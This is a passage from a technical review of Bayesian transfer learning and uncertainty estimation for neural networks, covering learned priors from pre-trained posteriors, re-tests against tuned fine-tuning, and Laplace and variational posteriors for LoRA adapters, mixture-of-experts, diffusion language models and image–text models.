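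With a weight decay of $10^{-8}$, no temperature down to $10^{-15}$ gave reasonable results. This failure is worrying because the learned curvature should matter most when weight decay is weak. By the conversion in the first section, this decay with a million images means a prior precision of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 10 in every direction that the data don't constrain. That is far too wide for the weights of a trained network, but a temperature of $10^{-15}$ divides all standard deviations by about 30 million, which should be more than enough to correct this. Either some variances were enormous, as can happen when a merged Kronecker product loses the prior in some directions, or something other than the width went wrong.

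### A new column for every task

Progressive neural networks learn tasks in sequence by adding a copy of the network, called a column, for each new task. The older columns stay frozen, so the network can't forget earlier tasks. Lateral connections pass features from older columns to the new one. Memory use grows with every task.

Schnaus and colleagues made a Bayesian version of progressive neural networks. The main part of each column uses the ImageNet posterior as its prior. A lateral connection instead takes its prior from the posterior of the corresponding layer in the older column, because that layer has already learned to use the features the connection receives. While a new column trains, the method samples the weights of the older columns so that the new column learns to tolerate small changes in their features. Only the new column and its connections add to the divergence in the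 PAC-Bayes bound.

They tested this on photographs of household objects from the Washington RGB-D dataset, ordered to imitate a robot meeting one kind of object after another. In each task, the network had to tell individual objects apart. The columns were ResNet-50 networks with four lateral connections. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the two tasks that account for most of the differences, and the average over all six tasks.

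| Network | Staplers | Apples | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive, weight decay $10^{-5}$ | 90.7 ± 2.3 | 94.1 ± 3.2 | 96.7 ± 1.2 |
| Progressive, with dropout | 92.7 ± 0.8 | 90.4 ± 5.1 | 96.4 ± 1.2 |
| Bayesian, isotropic prior around zero | 91.9 ± 1.7 | 87.7 ± 7.8 | 95.2 ± 2.4 |
| Bayesian, isotropic prior around pre-trained weights | 93.1 ± 0.6 | 87.8 ± 6.6 | 96.0 ± 1.4 |
| Bayesian, learned prior | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 95.1 ± 4.7 | 97.3 ± 1.2 |

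The learned prior has the best average, but its lead of 0.6 points over the ordinary progressive network is smaller than the spread between runs. Its lead of 1.3 points over the isotropic prior with the same mean comes almost entirely from the apples, where the spreads are largest. The number of runs is unclear, since the paper gives it as both five and two. The result is consistent with a small benefit but doesn't establish one. It covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty estimates improved.

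### A few examples per class

A prior should matter most when data are scarce, so Schnaus and colleagues also tested few-shot learning, using the ImageNet posterior of ResNet-50 as the prior. The eight target datasets covered everyday objects (CIFAR-100 and Caltech 101), aerial views, pets, textures, tissue samples from colorectal cancer, birds and cars. CIFAR-10 provided the OOD inputs. They compared their method with an ordinary network, dropout, an ensemble of five networks and a Laplace approximation with an isotropic prior. They averaged all posterior predictions over 100 sampled networks.

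Averaged over the datasets, the learned prior often gave better accuracy and calibration than the competing methods with up to 25 examples per class. It clearly beat the isotropic prior in the same set-up. The comparison with the ordinary baselines was fair, since they were tuned over ten weight decays and several learning rates. Among the Laplace variants, choosing the scales with McAllester's bound often produced the best model, which suggests that the bound is a useful objective for this purpose even when it is loose.

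The learned prior did not do best on every dataset. On the tissue samples, the isotropic prior did better. On the pets, both the ordinary network and a standard Bayesian network were more accurate and better at ranking likely mistakes. Schnaus and colleagues expect such losses because a learned prior assumes a related source task. This explanation fits the tissue samples, since microscope pictures of tissue look nothing like ImageNet photographs, but it does not fit the pets, because ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds of dog. For the pets, the pre-trained weights may already be such a good starting point that the covariance adds little.

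### What temperatures of $10^{-10}$ and below imply

For the few-shot experiments, Schnaus and colleagues searched ten temperatures between $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-28}$. Temperatures this low make it hard to regard the learned distribution as a real posterior. The cold posteriors of Wenzel and colleagues predicted best at much higher temperatures, such as 0.1. At a temperature of $10^{-10}$, each example counts ten billion times and all standard deviations shrink by a factor of 100,000. At $10^{-28}$, they shrink by a factor of $10^{14}$.

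Conventions can explain part of this. If the code averages the Fisher matrix over the examples instead of summing it, the temperature also has to correct for the size of the dataset. For ImageNet, this accounts for a factor of about a million, leaving a factor of 10,000 unexplained at the warm end of the range and $10^{22}$ at the cold end.

If the original standard deviations were of ordinary size, the 100 sampled networks were practically identical. At $T=10^{-28}$, a standard deviation of 1 shrinks to $10^{-14}$, but computers usually store a weight of 0.01 with a precision of about $10^{-9}$, so sampling would not change the weight. The better accuracy and calibration would then be due to the trained weights $\theta_1$, which the quadratic penalty improves without any sampling. Alternatively, some variances were so large that only an extreme temperature made the samples usable. The samples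 may then differ, but the covariance is a very poor approximation to the posterior. The baselines did not include a single network trained with the learned penalty, which would be an obvious control.

Such temperatures also undo the PAC-Bayes scaling. Dividing the covariance by $10^{10}$ adds at least 11 to the divergence for each weight if the posterior was no wider than the prior. For ResNet-50, which has 25 million weights, the total increase is at least 275 million. With 5,000 training images, McAllester's bound on the error rate would then be about 166, and any bound above 1 is vacuous. The few-shot results are therefore evidence that source curvature makes a useful training penalty, but only weak evidence that a Kronecker-structured posterior describes the network's uncertainty.

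### A low-rank prior from self-supervised pre-training

In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) developed a similar idea at about the same time, without Kronecker products. They ran the missing control by comparing a single network trained with a learned prior to an average over sampled networks.

Their prior is a Gaussian that SWAG fits to weights from late in training. Its covariance $\Sigma$ is the sum of a diagonal matrix and a low-rank one, usually of rank 5. The source network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, a self-supervised method. The new output layer gets a zero-mean prior. They sampled the target posterior with stochastic-gradient methods, which do not require it to be Gaussian.

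The prior covariance is $\lambda\Sigma$, with $\lambda\ge1$ chosen on a validation set. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue that an unscaled source posterior is too concentrated because the source and target tasks differ. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended strongly on $\lambda$, and too small a value lowered it much more than too large a one. Unlike the scales in McAllester's bound, $\lambda$ changes the prior itself, so it can weaken the influence of an unhelpful source task. Choosing $\lambda$ this way lets target data influence the prior, however, which rules out a standard PAC-Bayes guarantee on the same data.

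They reported these error rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0 | 36.8 | 4.4 |
| Ensemble of fine-tuned networks | 57.0 | 32.3 | 4.6 |
| Learned prior, one network | 49.3 | 26.8 | 4.2 |
| Learned prior, sampled networks | 43.1 | 21.6 | 4.0 |

With 1,000 images, the learned penalty alone reduced error by ten points, and sampling reduced it by another five. With the full dataset, little of the advantage remained. The ensemble gained less than the sampled posterior, probably because all its members start from the same pre-trained weights and stay close together. Sampling also gave the best negative log-likelihood and calibration.

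The prior's covariance also contributes information beyond its mean. On CIFAR-100, a prior with a low-rank covariance beat an isotropic prior centred on the same pre-trained weights at every dataset size. Accuracy rose sharply over the first few ranks and then levelled off. Moving the weights along the prior's five widest directions raised the CIFAR-10 test loss much less than moving them in random directions, so the covariance contains information about the new task.

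Learning the prior takes about as much computation as 30 extra epochs of pre-training, but this is done only once. Training a single network with it takes no more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. Sampling takes about five times as much computation for training and ten times as much for each prediction. Low temperatures appear here too. The search for the classification tasks ran from 1 down to $10^{-8}$, and the image segmentation experiments used $2\times10^{-8}$. The meaning of these numbers depends on how the code scales the loss, so they are not directly comparable with those of Schnaus and colleagues.

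### Re-tests against well-tuned fine-tuning

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, tried to extend these gains to medical images and found that much of the advantage disappeared. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, their ordinary fine-tuning reached about 81% accuracy, compared with the roughly 64% previously reported. Another group had independently reached about 80% with the same architecture.

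They used the pre-trained weights and covariance released by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, and trained single networks without sampling. They tuned the settings on a fifth of the training images, separately for each method, dataset size and random training set. The three priors were an isotropic one centred on zero, an isotropic one centred on the pre-trained weights, and the low-rank one. Training started from the same pre-trained weights with all three. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for the skin lesions, where it shows AUROC times 100.

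| Target task | Training images | Around zero | Around pre-trained weights | Low-rank covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 80.9 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Pets | 370 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 57.4 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Aircraft | 1,000 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Skin lesions | 1,000 | 85.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 |

Informative priors still help on some tasks. On the aircraft dataset they add more than ten points, but the isotropic prior around the pre-trained weights achieves the same gain, so the learned covariance contributes nothing. On CIFAR-10 and the pets dataset, the covariance adds about two points. With a single image per class, the learned priors did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the pets dataset (about 7% against 17%). That comparison is unreliable because holding out any image for tuning removes its whole class from the training set.

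The benefit of the covariance is slightly clearer in the negative log-likelihood. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, this was 0.71 for the prior centered at zero, 0.68 with the pre-trained mean and 0.58 with the low-rank covariance. On the pets dataset with 3,441 images, the low-rank prior lowered it from 0.59 to 0.52 with almost no change in accuracy. But on the aircraft dataset with 5,000 images, the low-rank prior had the worst value of the three.

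Harvey and colleagues also found two errors in the released code. One made the low-rank part of the covariance grow with $\lambda^2$ instead of $\lambda$, and the other applied weight decay on top of the learned prior. Neither error explains why ordinary fine-tuning had looked so poor. Their best guess is that the earlier baseline had been tuned less carefully than the new method.

The re-test did not include sampling, so it does not refute the claim that averaging over a posterior helps. Still, its ordinary fine-tuned network had an error of 19% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, lower than the 21.6% reported for sampled networks with the learned prior. The re-test also did not include Kronecker-structured priors. A covariance of rank 5 is a crude description of a network with 23 million weights, and one Kronecker product per layer may do better. To show this, a Kronecker-structured prior would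 have to beat a well-tuned isotropic prior centered on the pre-trained weights, which is a much stronger baseline than a prior centered on zero.

### Informative priors since the re-test

Much of the later work concerns how strong the prior should be. *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2024) replaces grid search with a method that learns the prior's strength during training, using an objective that gives extra weight to the data. This approach reached accuracy comparable to grid search in far less computing time. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) extends the comparison to a newer image classifier, ConvNeXt-Tiny, and to methods that set the strength from a Laplace approximation.

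*σTransfer* (2026) tunes the prior precision on a small network and reuses it on a large one. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, settings from a network of width 128 worked almost as well at width 4,096, with an average gap in negative log-likelihood of at most 0.006. These posteriors covered only the last layer, so the result is weak evidence about a prior for a whole network.

Statisticians face the same question with simpler models. A power prior raises the likelihood of the source data to a power between zero and one, which for a Gaussian multiplies the source precision by that power. Bretherton, Bon and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Bayesian Transfer Learning*, write that it is not always clear when such transfer works best, or whether it improves inference at all. They propose checking this with leave-one-out cross-validation on the target data, which predicts each example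 from all the others. That check would detect cases like the tissue samples, where the source prior did harm.

In applications, many priors still use only the mean. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) centres the priors of a chemistry model on weights learned from simulations. *Bayesian Distance-to-Set Models* (2026) criticises priors built from a point estimate for discarding the source posterior's uncertainty, which can be large unless the source dataset is very large. Full use of the source posterior remains rare. *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025), which adapts models of the forces between atoms, calls priors with pre-trained knowledge "very underutilized" and reports finding only two earlier attempts.

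Computing $F_0$ requires the source data, which the developers of large models seldom release. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses surrogate data instead and computes the curvature only for LoRA adapters, the small trainable updates added to a frozen network. It offers diagonal and Kronecker-factored versions. The quadratic penalty is the same as in the two-stage procedure, but its purpose is to preserve what the model could do before fine-tuning. A strong pull towards the source weights suits that purpose, but a prior for a new task must also allow weights that the source data would have ruled out.

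## Posteriors for language and vision-language models

LLaMA2-7B, a language model on which several groups have tested Bayesian methods, has seven billion weights, almost 300 times as many as ResNet-50. At that size, even one Kronecker product per layer takes too much memory. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the weight matrix and each of the two Kronecker factors have 16.8 million entries, so the factors need twice as much memory as the weights. Methods for large models therefore place a distribution over a small subset of the weights and fix the rest at single values, and the choice of subset determines what uncertainty the posterior can represent.

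### Laplace-LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model without changing its pre-trained weight matrices. It freezes each chosen matrix $W_0$ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+UD.$$

$D$ maps the layer's inputs to $r$ numbers, and $U$ maps these to the outputs. (LoRA papers usually write $BA$ for this product, but $U$ and $D$ avoid confusion with the Kronecker factors.) With $r=8$, 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the adapter has 65,536 weights. $U$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from exactly the pre-trained model.

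Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation only to the adapters. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, runs after ordinary fine-tuning and does not change the fine-tuned weights. In LLaMA2-7B, they placed adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers and on the output layer, for a total of about six million weights. A full covariance matrix for these weights would still have $3.6\times10^{13}$ entries, so they used KFAC.

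Each adapter is treated as two linear layers in a row. The first, with weights $D$, has 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs, so its input factor is 4,096 by 4,096 and its gradient factor is 8 by 8. The second, with weights $U$, has 8 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so the factor sizes are swapped. Each layer's large factor has 512 times as many entries as its weight matrix, and storing it would cancel the memory savings of LoRA.

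Yang and colleagues therefore keep only a low-rank version of the large factor. For each batch, they append the new vectors to the $k$ columns already stored and use a truncated singular value decomposition to reduce the result to its leading $k$ components. They never form the full factor, even temporarily. In the dropped directions, the data contribute no precision and only the prior's $\tau$ remains, so compression can widen the KFAC posterior but cannot narrow it.

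To set $\tau$, they maximise the model evidence, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior. Under the Laplace approximation its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathcal D)\approx\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta^*)+\frac12\sum_i\Big[\log\frac{\tau}{\tau+\lambda_i}-\tau\,\theta_i^{*2}\Big],$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the approximate Fisher matrix. A larger $\tau$ improves the logarithm but increases the penalty on the weights. With the weights held fixed, the two balance at $\tau=\gamma/\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$, where $\gamma=\sum_i\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\tau)$ roughly counts the directions that the data determine. This needs no held-out examples, an advantage when the training set is small.

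Yang and colleagues make predictions by sampling the linearised network's logits for the possible answers and averaging the softmax probabilities. They found that closed-form approximations, including a generalisation of MacKay's correction, did considerably worse, perhaps because they ignore correlations between the logits.

### Results on small question sets

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. The table shows results for three of them after 5,000 training steps, with $\tau$ chosen using the evidence. Each pair of numbers gives the calibration error (in per cent) and the NLL.

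| Method | Winogrande-small | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 31.2 / 3.15 | 31.0 / 3.28 | 16.1 / 0.99 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 24.7 / 2.46 | 21.9 / 2.32 | 13.3 / 0.87 |
| Laplace, output layer only | 22.8 / 0.98 | 18.2 / 1.21 | 15.8 / 0.97 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 2.1 / 0.60 | 7.4 / 0.88 | 6.4 / 0.65 |

The Laplace posterior lowers the NLL on Winogrande-small from 3.15 to 0.60, but the ordinary model's 3.15 is far worse than the 0.69 of a coin toss between the two possible answers. The training set has 640 examples, and 5,000 steps with four examples per step amount to 31 passes over it. All methods have an accuracy of about 67% on this set. A model with that accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 67% would have an NLL of 0.63, which is only slightly worse than the Laplace posterior's.

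A comparison with temperature scaling, a simpler method, supports this reading. When Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data for tuning, temperature scaling removed most of the overconfidence. Laplace-LoRA still had a lower NLL on all six datasets, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. Its calibration error was lower on five datasets and higher on ARC-Challenge (7.5% against 4.6%). Its clearest practical advantage is that it also works without held-out data.

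They then took the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on other subjects. These are the results for the more distant ones:

| Subject | Accuracy, Laplace | Calibration error, ordinary → Laplace | NLL, ordinary → Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 45.1% | 34.2% → 15.8% | 1.90 → 1.35 |
| Engineering | 39.1% | 38.4% → 25.5% | 2.19 → 1.58 |
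| Law | 37.3% | 35.2% → 24.7% | 2.12 → 1.74 |
| Health | 49.1% | 34.2% → 17.9% | 2.09 → 1.50 |

The posterior helps in every subject, but the probabilities are still not good. Assigning a probability of 0.25 to each of the four possible answers gives an NLL of 1.39. Laplace-LoRA has a worse NLL than this in engineering, law and health, even though it answers more questions correctly than random guessing would.

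### Doubt about the adaptation only

Laplace-LoRA keeps all the pre-trained weights deterministic and computes curvature only from the fine-tuning examples. Its posterior therefore represents uncertainty about how to adapt the model but leaves out uncertainty about what the model learned in pre-training.

Suppose pre-training has left a wrong fact about contract law in $W_0$. Every network drawn from the posterior has the same $W_0$, so their answers about that fact vary only through changes to the adapters. The spread of those changes depends on the fine-tuning questions and the prior, not on how much text about contracts was in the pre-training data. The variance may still grow on unfamiliar inputs, because these can produce unusual activations in the adapters, but an error in the frozen weights can still lead every sampled network to give the same confident wrong answer.

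### A small core between fixed projections

An adapter can have far fewer uncertain weights than LoRA gives it. Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, put a small square matrix $R$ in the middle,

$$W=W_0+URD,$$

and give only $R$ a distribution. At rank 8, $R$ has 64 weights, about a thousandth of the number in a LoRA adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. By default, $U$ and $D$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W_0$ and stay fixed, so fine-tuning can only recombine the strongest directions of the pre-trained matrix.

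The distribution over $R$ implies one over the whole update. Since $\text{vec}(URD)=(D^\top\otimes U)\,\text{vec}(R)$, its covariance is

$$(D^\top\otimes U)\,\Sigma_R\,(D^\top\otimes U)^\top.$$

We can avoid writing this matrix out by sampling $R$ and multiplying by $U$ and $D$. KFAC is also simpler, because the inputs to $R$, $Da$, and its output gradients, $U^\top g$, are vectors of length $r$. Both Kronecker factors are therefore small $r \times r$ matrices that don't need compression.

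With RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, random projections at rank 8 greatly reduced accuracy and worsened the NLL on the two largest datasets. Projections from the singular value decomposition did much better, and weighting the decomposition by the layer's typical inputs helped a little more. A Kronecker-factored covariance did not make up for poor projections.

Dubovik and colleagues also tried a variant that trains $U$ and $D$ along with $R$ and freezes them before fitting the posterior. They compared both variants with the published results of Laplace-LoRA on LLaMA2-7B. Cells with three numbers give accuracy (%), calibration error (%) and NLL.

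| Posterior | Numbers in the posterior | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 5.6 million | 78.9 / 6.4 / 0.65 | 65.3 / 7.4 / 0.88 |
| Fixed projections, rank 100 | 4.5 million | 80.2 / 10.7 / 0.63 | 63.1 / 9.6 / 0.98 |
| Fixed projections, rank 32 | 0.4 million | 75.4 / 6.0 / 0.67 | 53.6 / 6.0 / 1.09 |
| Trained projections, 10 million weights | 16,000 | 80.6 / 6.5 / 0.60 | 68.8 / 6.4 / 0.88 |
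| Trained projections, 4 million weights | 8,100 | 78.8 / 10.1 / 0.77 | 65.4 / 10.0 / 0.99 |

In the fourth row, a posterior with 16,000 numbers is about as well calibrated as one with 5.6 million, and the model is more accurate. However, that model has adapters on more layers than Laplace-LoRA and more than twice as many trained weights. The last row is a fairer comparison because the number of trained weights is similar, and there the smaller posterior has clearly worse calibration and NLL on both datasets. At rank 32, the low calibration error on ARC-Challenge comes with a loss of almost 12 points in accuracy.

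To test detection of unfamiliar inputs, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to judge whether sentences are grammatical, then measured how well its uncertainty separated those sentences from two other text datasets. With a SWAG posterior over $R$, the entropy of its predictions gave an AUROC of 0.73 for the first dataset and 0.74 for the second. The same network without a posterior scored 0.70 and 0.84, so averaging over weights raised the AUROC slightly for the first dataset and lowered it for the second. The epistemic part of the uncertainty alone did worse on both, at 0.58 and 0.64.

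### Expert layers

In a mixture-of-experts language model, many layers contain dozens of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) places the posterior on the experts' existing weights instead of on adapters. Only the second of each expert's two linear layers gets a distribution. The first layer, the router and the attention layers remain deterministic.

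Each expert has its own Kronecker product, computed from the tokens that reach it. An expert that receives few tokens during fine-tuning therefore keeps a wide posterior, and predictions for later inputs that use it are more uncertain. The posterior does not account for the possibility that the router chose the wrong expert.

Both factors are large here, so both need compression. Dialameh and colleagues give the example of a layer with 11,008 inputs and 4,096 outputs. If both factors have rank 10, the data inform at most $10\times10=100$ directions out of 45 million. In all other directions, the posterior is as wide as an isotropic prior. That prior contains no information from pre-training, although pre-training largely determined these weights. The natural remedy would be to learn the prior from a source task, as Schnaus and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, but this would require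 pre-training data and much more memory.

They tested Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE-16B. For the DeepSeek model, they report these calibration errors in per cent:

| Method | Winogrande-small | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.6 | 23.3 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Average of recent checkpoints | 31.0 | 20.3 | 12.4 | 8.8 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 4.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
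| Posterior over experts | 2.5 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 11.5 |

The expert posterior does slightly better than Laplace-LoRA throughout. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, both do worse than using no posterior, although Dialameh and colleagues write that their method has the best calibration error on every benchmark.

Most of the baseline figures in the Qwen results are identical to those that Yang and colleagues published for LLaMA2-7B, so the comparison may be between different models. For example, ordinary fine-tuning on Winogrande-small has an accuracy of 67.4%, a calibration error of 31.2% and an NLL of 3.15 in both papers.

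The results under distribution shift, for models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, are also hard to trust. With the shift, DeepSeek's calibration errors on Winogrande-small rise by about 5% for every method, from 32.6 to 34.2 for ordinary fine-tuning, from 25.8 to 27.1 for an ensemble, and from 2.5 to 2.6 for the expert posterior. Qwen's errors on ARC-Challenge all fall by about 4%. Separate models and methods are very unlikely to change in such uniform proportions, so these numbers need an independent check.

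Dialameh and colleagues tested which layers most need a posterior by making the experts in one quarter of the layers deterministic and measuring calibration on OpenBookQA. Doing this in the last quarter raised the Qwen model's calibration error from 5.8% to 6.6%, while doing it in the first quarter raised it to 13.5%. The DeepSeek model behaved similarly. This agrees with the weak results of Laplace-LoRA when only the output layer had a posterior.

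### A released checkpoint without fine-tuning

*Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) builds a posterior around a released model without fine-tuning. Diffusion language models start with masks in place of words, rather than writing from left to right. At each step, they predict all masked positions at once and commit to some of these predictions. The order matters because a wrong commitment becomes part of the context for every later step. The paper uses the posterior to decide which positions to fill first.

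The method attaches LoRA adapters to the query and value matrices of the last one to four layers, but does not train them. $U$ stays at zero and $D$ at its random initial value $D_0$, so the posterior is centred exactly on the released model. The curvature is computed from example prompts, with labels sampled from the model's own predictions. This Gaussian is a true Laplace approximation only if the released weights minimise the loss on the example data, which is not guaranteed.

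The zero in $U$ has an odd consequence. The gradient with respect to $D$ contains $U$ as a factor, so it is zero for every example, and the Fisher matrix for $D$ is zero too. The posterior of $D$ is therefore identical to its prior. For $U$, the precision is one Kronecker product plus the prior. A draw changes the layer by an amount proportional to

$$\delta U\,D_0+\delta U\,\delta D,$$

where $\delta U$ and $\delta D$ are the random deviations. A linearised network would ignore the second term, but Jiang and Park run the real network with sampled weights, so the prior-only spread in $D$ affects the predictions.

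The spread in $U$ also comes mostly from the prior. With adapters of rank 8 and a large factor of rank 10, the data inform at most 80 directions in each matrix, so the prior precision has a strong effect. On 128 programming problems, with four uncertain layers, accuracy was 59% at a prior precision of 500, 46% at 200 and zero at 100. The prior's standard deviation is only 2.2 times as large at 100 as at 500, so a modest increase in it can make the posterior useless.

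At each step, the method averages the predictions of ten sampled networks and fills the positions whose average prediction has the lowest entropy. It uses this total entropy rather than the mutual information because the mutual information is low when all the networks agree that a position is still ambiguous, and such a position should be filled later.

The table gives accuracy and then calibration error, both in per cent, for Dream, a seven-billion-weight model. The usual rule fills positions whose top probability exceeds a threshold. The middle column shows a control that orders positions by entropy but uses only the released weights. The posterior uses the settings that Jiang and Park label as best for calibration, except on MATH500, where they give only one setting.

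| Task | Threshold | Entropy, released weights | Entropy, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 57.6 / 29.2 | 57.0 / 29.0 | 56.7 / 16.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 / 30.9 | 57.3 / 27.3 | 55.1 / 20.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 / 10.0 | 78.2 / 7.1 | 76.9 / 6.5 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 42.4 / 45.5 | 40.0 / 46.3 | 43.5 / 42.7 |
| Sudoku | 97.6 / 3.1 | 97.6 / 3.0 | 97.4 / 3.0 |
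| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 18.9 / 66.5 | 23.9 / 60.1 | 27.8 / 25.7 |

The posterior clearly improves calibration on the programming tasks and Countdown. Encouragingly, the posterior fitted on MBPP also helps on HumanEval, a related dataset. On GSM8K, most of the gain comes from ordering by entropy, which does not require a posterior.

The results for a second model, LLaDA-8B, are weaker. On four of the six tasks, the posterior's calibration error was within one point of the entropy control's. The posterior was also less accurate than the threshold rule on MATH500 (35.4% versus 38.0%) and Countdown (28.8% versus 35.1%).

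### Image–text models

CLIP and SigLIP have one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space, where the cosine similarity between two vectors measures how well a picture matches a caption. They classify a picture by comparing it with a caption for each class. *Post-Hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces BayesVLM, which puts a Laplace posterior on the two final projections, keeps the rest of both encoders deterministic, and requires no further training.

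The training loss is an obstacle for CLIP because it compares each image with all the captions in a batch. It therefore does not split into a separate term for each example, as KFAC assumes. BayesVLM deals with one encoder at a time and treats the other's vectors as constants. Each projection then has one Kronecker product. Let $h$ be the input to the projection, with trained weights $W^*$. The projection is linear, so the output vector is Gaussian with mean $W^*h$ and, leaving the prior aside, covariance

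$$\tfrac1N\,(h^\top A^{-1}h)\,B^{-1}.$$

An input that looks unusual to the last layer thus has a wider distribution, as in the linearised prediction for a single layer.

The remaining step is from two uncertain vectors to an uncertain similarity. If their coordinates have means $\mu_i$ and $\nu_i$ and variances $s_i^2$ and $t_i^2$, the expected similarity is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i\mu_i\nu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\mu_i^2+s_i^2)}\;\sqrt{\sum_i(\nu_i^2+t_i^2)}}.$$

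Uncertainty makes the vectors longer on average, which pulls all similarities towards zero. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 with two captions, and the model multiplies similarities by 100 before the softmax. The first caption then has a probability of 0.993. If the image's variances sum to 56% of the squared length of its mean vector, both similarities shrink by a fifth and the probability falls to 0.982. The variance of the similarities then lowers the confidence further.

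BayesVLM computes the curvature for its posterior from image–caption pairs and the pre-training loss. Unlike an adapter posterior, it can therefore represent some uncertainty about the pre-trained weights, but only those in the last layer of each encoder. If an earlier layer maps an unusual image to typical features, the posterior cannot detect that the image is unusual. The paper reports that its predictions are better calibrated than those of its baselines. It also reports that using the uncertainty to choose which images to label lets a model learn a new task from fewer labels.

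### Learning the spread during fine-tuning

Instead of fitting a posterior after training, variational methods learn a distribution $q$ during training by maximising

$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $p$ is the prior. The first term rewards weights that fit the data on average over the whole distribution, and the second keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow. Unlike a Laplace approximation, this also changes the centre of the posterior.

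Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, use this approach for adapters. Despite the similar name, their method is different from Laplace-LoRA. They borrow an idea from sparse Gaussian processes, in which a few "inducing" variables control a much larger object. Each adapter matrix, for example $D$, has its own small random matrix $M$, usually 9 by 9:

$$D=T_1MT_2+\text{noise}.$$

The maps $T_1$ and $T_2$ are learned but deterministic, and so are the pre-trained weights. The prior covariance of $M$ is a Kronecker product of two learned matrices, so the Kronecker structure here describes the prior rather than the curvature of the loss. The posterior of $M$ is a Gaussian with independent entries, transformed by a normalising flow, an invertible function that can give it a more flexible shape.

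On LLaMA2-7B, Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA is more accurate than Laplace-LoRA on all six question sets, for instance 81.6% against 78.1% on OpenBookQA. Its calibration error is lower on the two Winogrande sets and higher on the other four. Its NLL is lower than Laplace-LoRA's on those four, but on Winogrande-small it is 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 obtained by giving both answers equal probability.

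The flow mainly improves accuracy. On OpenBookQA, removing it lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 79.0% but raised calibration error only from 5.7% to 5.8%.

They also trained with label smoothing, which takes 10% of the target probability from the correct answer and spreads it over the alternatives. This alone discourages overconfidence. For comparison, they used the Laplace-LoRA figures that Yang and colleagues had published for the version tuned on held-out data, so those models probably had no label smoothing. Label smoothing, rather than the posterior, may therefore explain part of the difference.

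They report these pairs of calibration error (in per cent) and NLL under the same distribution shift as before, from OpenBookQA to other subjects.

| Subject | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 16.4 / 1.31 | 14.5 / 1.26 | 11.1 / 1.22 |
| Engineering | 16.1 / 1.32 | 12.8 / 1.27 | 20.4 / 1.26 |
| Law | 22.7 / 1.65 | 23.9 / 1.68 | 16.5 / 1.42 |
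| Health | 17.4 / 1.36 | 17.6 / 1.35 | 12.9 / 1.20 |

Bayesian-LoRA has the best calibration in three of the four subjects. On the easier ARC questions, which resemble the fine-tuning data more closely, Laplace-LoRA was better calibrated. Laplace-LoRA also does better here than in the main results of Yang and colleagues, where its calibration error in engineering was 25.5%. The settings and the checkpoint evidently matter as much as the choice between these methods. In law, even the best posterior has an NLL above 1.39, which is slightly worse than assigning equal probabilities to all answers.

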